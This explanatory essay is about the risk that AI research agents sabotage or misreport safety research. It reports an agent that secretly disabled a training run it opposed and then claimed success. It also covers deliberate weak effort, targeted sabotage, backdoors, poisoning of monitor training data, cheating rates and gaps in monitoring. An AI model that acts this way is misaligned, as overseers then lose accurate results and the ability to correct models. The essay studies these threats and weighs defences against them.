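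Checking every result is hard because a paper may not reveal what happened in the experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as research agents in a simulated AI lab whose team had scheduled a training run that the agent objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the training run in 11 of 20 trials. In one, it made the key training step do nothing and reported that the run had completed successfully.

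The logs looked normal, and the team had wrongly assumed that any completed run had followed the approved experiment. The agent admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved settings. If the lead hadn't asked, the team would have released the model believing it had received the training.

The other 11 models combined made one covert change in 220 runs. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 of its 20 runs the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Its 55% rate is therefore a poor estimate for real research. The case is still a good reason to compare a paper with the files and settings behind it.

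The effect of a single research result depends on who will rely on it. One of the example questions Buhl and colleagues give for their agent is how a computer-using agent should store its context, and a wrong answer might only make some software slower. Another is how to better remove knowledge from a model. If that knowledge concerned weapons, a false report of success could leave it in every later model. A developer therefore can't assess the stakes of "AI research" as a whole and has to sort the questions by what depends on the answers.

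Errors can add up even if no agent remembers its previous run. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* described how slightly misreported results could compound until the company trusted a safeguard that a model could later exploit. Resets make it harder for an agent to plan this, but researchers often want an agent to remember what it has tried. In the simulated lab, the agent had worked on one project for two months and kept its full history.

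To withdraw a false result, the developer has to know what relied on it. A paper from March might influence an experiment in April and a training run in May, neither of which cites it. The developer also needs an earlier version to restore. The simulated lab had set its training run to overwrite the existing model if the run succeeded, so the team could have restored the old version only if it had kept another copy.

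### One altered number

Suppose the offline agent tests a new training method that should make models cheat less. With the usual training, a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 test tasks. With the new method it cheats on 90, but the agent records 9, so the paper reports that the method cuts cheating by 91%, when the true figure is 10%. The company adopts the new method instead of a slower one that would have cut the number to 20, and its next model cheats on 90 tasks in 1,000.

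A single bad action caused all of this. The agent may have wanted to mislead the company, or it may have dropped a zero while copying. Every later step, including the write-up, the debates about the paper and the choice of the better-looking method, could be done honestly and competently. The catastrophe threshold for this harm is therefore 1, unless somebody checks the number against the raw results.

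How much the company can undo depends on when someone finds the error:

| When someone finds it | What the company can do | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| During the run | Correct the number | Almost nothing |
| After the paper leaves the data center | Withdraw the paper | Time spent on it and on questions it prompted |
| After the company adopts the method | Return to the slower method | Work that relied on the new one |
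| After the next model's training | Retrain from an earlier copy | Weeks of time and the cost of training |
| After people start using the model | Stop using it | Whatever the model has already done, including its effects on later research |

The reset that stops an agent from building on its earlier errors also makes them harder to find, because it deletes the raw results. Anyone could count the 90 cases while those results are still on the machines, but after the reset only the paper is left.

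Before each reset, the company could copy the raw results to storage that the agent can't change. But every extra file that leaves the data center could carry malicious code. It would be safer to keep the copy on an isolated machine, where simple software recounts the cases and sends out only the total.

The company can still find the error when it tests the finished model. If it repeats the 1,000 tasks with separate code, it will see about 90 cases of cheating and lose only the cost of the training. The test works because the cheating is common and visible. If the method were supposed to stop a model from misbehaving when it detects no monitoring, the new model might pass the test even if the method had failed.

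Even rare errors of this kind can matter. In the earlier sabotage example, the agent takes an average of one bad action per run. If one bad action in 100 reverses a paper's conclusion, an agent that does two runs a day would write about seven false papers a year. If the errors are independent and the checks stop 90% of these papers, the company has about a 52% chance of accepting at least one that year. Most false papers would concern minor matters, but the company wouldn't know which results were false.

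### How research agents work now

Agents at AI companies work under much looser restrictions than the offline agent. According to thezvi, Claude now does tasks that used to take a large share of engineering time at Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in February that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without a human operator. These agents change the company's systems directly, so a bad action can take effect before anyone writes up the work.

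Agents that do AI research can also run for longer than 12 hours and share infrastructure with one another, as in the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Resetting one agent's environment would not undo changes it had made elsewhere.

People still review much of the work, though perhaps less than before. In April, Anthropic said that no critical part of its research relied on Claude without measures such as human review and validation of important results. It expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable. The August report leads thezvi to infer that Claude Opus 4.8 now does most of the company's internal code reviews, which people used to do. An AI reviewer can read every change, but it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

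thezvi also criticizes Anthropic for leaving out of its monitoring any step in which a model uses no tools. That may be reasonable for finding deleted files, but much of research consists of advice. An agent that persuades a researcher to skip an important experiment may never use a tool to do it.

Checks can also fall behind as research speeds up. thezvi reports that Anthropic believes AI has sped up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Suppose a team can carefully check 5 results a week. If its agents produce 10 results a week, half will go unchecked, and if they produce 50, 90% will. The team would then have to slow the agents down, rely on automated checks or stop claiming that someone checks every result.

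### Four ways to sabotage research

Four of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's August report concern research that shapes later models or the safeguards around them. The company's April assessment discusses the same four in detail:

| Route | What a model would do | Bad actions needed | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak effort | Deliberately do poor safety research | Very many, each simple | Staff may notice that it does worse on safety than on other work |
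| Targeted sabotage | Tamper with a few important experiments or add costly bugs | A few well-chosen ones | Anyone who saw one would probably recognize it as sabotage |
| Backdoors | Hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Many attempts, careful planning or both | Later models must find the weaknesses more easily than people do |
| Poisoned training data | Give a later model a harmful aim | More bad examples than one session can produce | Too few have no effect, and too many attract attention |

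A low error rate should protect best against deliberate weak effort, because weak effort requires the most bad actions to cause harm. But a judge may be unable to tell it from an honest mistake, so the measured error rate could leave out most of it. Anthropic relies partly on its staff to notice weak effort. For projects that are at least one employee's main priority, it expects that weak effort would not reverse the overall conclusions or make a specific experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long.

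That is a large allowance, since a safeguard that should take three months could take a year, and by then the company might have released the model that needed it. The estimate also leaves out projects that are nobody's main priority.

Anthropic argues that it could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. It also thinks catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones. This argument is weak for the altered number, because that sabotage takes only one attempt. Anthropic also expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results.

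Poisoning is easier if the target is a future AI monitor, because the model doesn't have to change a successor's aims in general. Anthropic says it usually reviews and filters the data for monitors less strictly than other training data. It also expects that better audits will make poisoned models harder to deploy. Until a developer has such audits, it should treat building a monitor's training data as high-stakes, even if the dataset is small and the work is routine.

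Agents can also damage research by accident. thezvi points out that OpenAI's agents corrupted part of the company's training process, and thereby its safety research, while trying to solve test problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could similarly work around a technical obstacle and leave a permanent security weakness behind. Showing that a model would not deliberately sabotage anything would not rule out these accidents.

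### What measured cheating rates can tell a developer

Tests of cheating give a rough idea of how common bad actions are. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in which a model could pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

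Gray Swan counted the runs that included cheating, and each run can contain many actions, so these rates don't estimate the error rate per action, ε. If every run had 1,000 actions and each run with cheating had one cheating action, even Gemini 3.8 Flash would have an error rate of only about six in 10,000. That is lower than the one in 1,000 in the sabotage example, although the model would cheat in most of its runs.

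The scenarios also gave the models a chance to cheat, which much ordinary work does not, so the rates could be too high as a guide to everyday behavior. The rates could also be too low as a measure of all bad actions, because they leave out honest mistakes and sabotage unrelated to passing a check.

The measured rate depends heavily on the kind of measurement. In ordinary use of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was dishonest about working around obstacles, or tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its individual responses. This is at least 4,000 times lower than Gray Swan's lowest rate, but it is for a different model and a narrower kind of behavior, and it includes only the cases that monitoring recognized.

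A research agent's cheating rate is more useful when combined with the number of chances it gets to cheat. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get such chances many times a day. If an agent gets 10 a day and cheats independently on 0.8% of them, it has about an 8% chance of cheating at least once that day. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 34%. The developer would still need to know how many instances of cheating could change a research result.

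More capable models will not necessarily cheat less. The security news site CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute found no link between capability and cheating in its tests, and that its researchers suspect training methods are the cause. Models often didn't admit to cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. Direct questions exposed the sabotage in the simulated lab, but a safety case can't rely on models to answer such questions honestly.

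### Replication, competing teams and slow adoption

Other people can repeat research, which gives some protection against false results. Suppose the company adopts a training method only after three teams have tested it with their own code. If one team's agent records 9 instead of 90, its result will disagree with the other two. The company would accept the false result only if the agents made matching errors in all three tests, which raises the catastrophe threshold from 1 to 3.

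The teams should use models from different developers where they can, because copies of one model may share its mistakes. In the simulated lab, 10 of the 12 models never secretly changed the experiment. If one of those 10 had repeated Gemini 3.1 Pro's work, it would probably have exposed the difference.

Competing teams have their own reasons to look for errors in each other's work. But rival companies can test only what a developer publishes, and the developer may already have used a method in its next model before publishing it. Waiting to adopt a method gives the teams time to find problems if they keep testing it in the meantime.

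Everyday use is less likely to reveal errors in safety research than in other AI research. If an agent falsely claims that a method halves the cost of training, the company will find out from its next bill. But it could take months to notice a false claim that a method removes a rare dangerous behavior, because the company may see nothing unusual in that time whether or not the method works.

Agents are also still too unreliable for researchers to accept their work without checking it. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to diagnose problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. thezvi reports that the company's most capable internal model scored 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

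In April, Anthropic counted researchers' limited trust in agents as moderate protection against low effort and weak protection against targeted sabotage. Researchers who expect mistakes look for them, and an unreliable agent is less likely to carry out a complicated plan. But it also makes more mistakes, so unreliability can reduce the risk of sabotage while increasing the risk of accidents. The protection will disappear if researchers come to trust agents before the agents deserve it.

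### What to do when the claim fails

If a developer can't show that a research agent is low-stakes, it can narrow the agent's tasks. It might exclude any work that goes straight into training a model or a monitor. The developer could also decide to use the agent's results only as grounds for adding safeguards, never for removing them. In the cheating example, the company would then have used the new method alongside the slower one. Unless the two methods interfered with each other, the company would have wasted some computing time because of the altered number, but the next model would have been no worse.

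Such a rule becomes burdensome if the company accumulates safeguards that it can't remove without human research. It also doesn't protect against a new safeguard that itself causes harm, such as a monitor that the agent designed to ignore certain attacks.

The developer can instead allow a wider range of questions but delay using the answers until someone has replicated them. The delay has to cover everything that builds on those answers. If replicating a result takes two weeks, the offline agent will finish 28 more runs before then, and some of them may rely on that result when it is false. The developer could label the papers from those runs as provisional and withdraw them together if the replication fails. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip the wait for the most promising results, which are often the ones that would do the most harm if they were false.

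A company can instead accept that the deployment is high-stakes and argue that checks would stop an attack. Balesni and colleagues sketch this argument for their dataset agent, using invented figures. Automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags. Half of the attacks that get through fail because the agent makes a mistake, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%. The company shuts the agent down after the first attack it catches, so repeated attempts barely raise that figure. The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's internal activity, and Balesni and colleagues note that nobody had yet validated this technique for this purpose.

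For high-stakes deployments, Buhl and colleagues suggest a screening step in which AI debaters judge several proposed actions before the agent takes one. The developer could train the agent on these proposals, just as online training uses completed actions, but a bad proposal would do no harm if the debate caught it.

Suppose each proposal has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad and the debates reject 90% of the bad ones. About one in 10,000 of the actions the agent carries out would then be bad. If errors are independent, the share of 1,000-action runs with at least one bad action would fall from 63% to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but the deployment would still be unsafe if one bad action were enough for a catastrophe.

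Even the 90% figure may be optimistic, because an agent already trained using the same judge will mostly make errors that the judge misses. Proposing more actions doesn't help if the judge can't tell which are bad. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" in screening but think it is worth trying hard to make it work.
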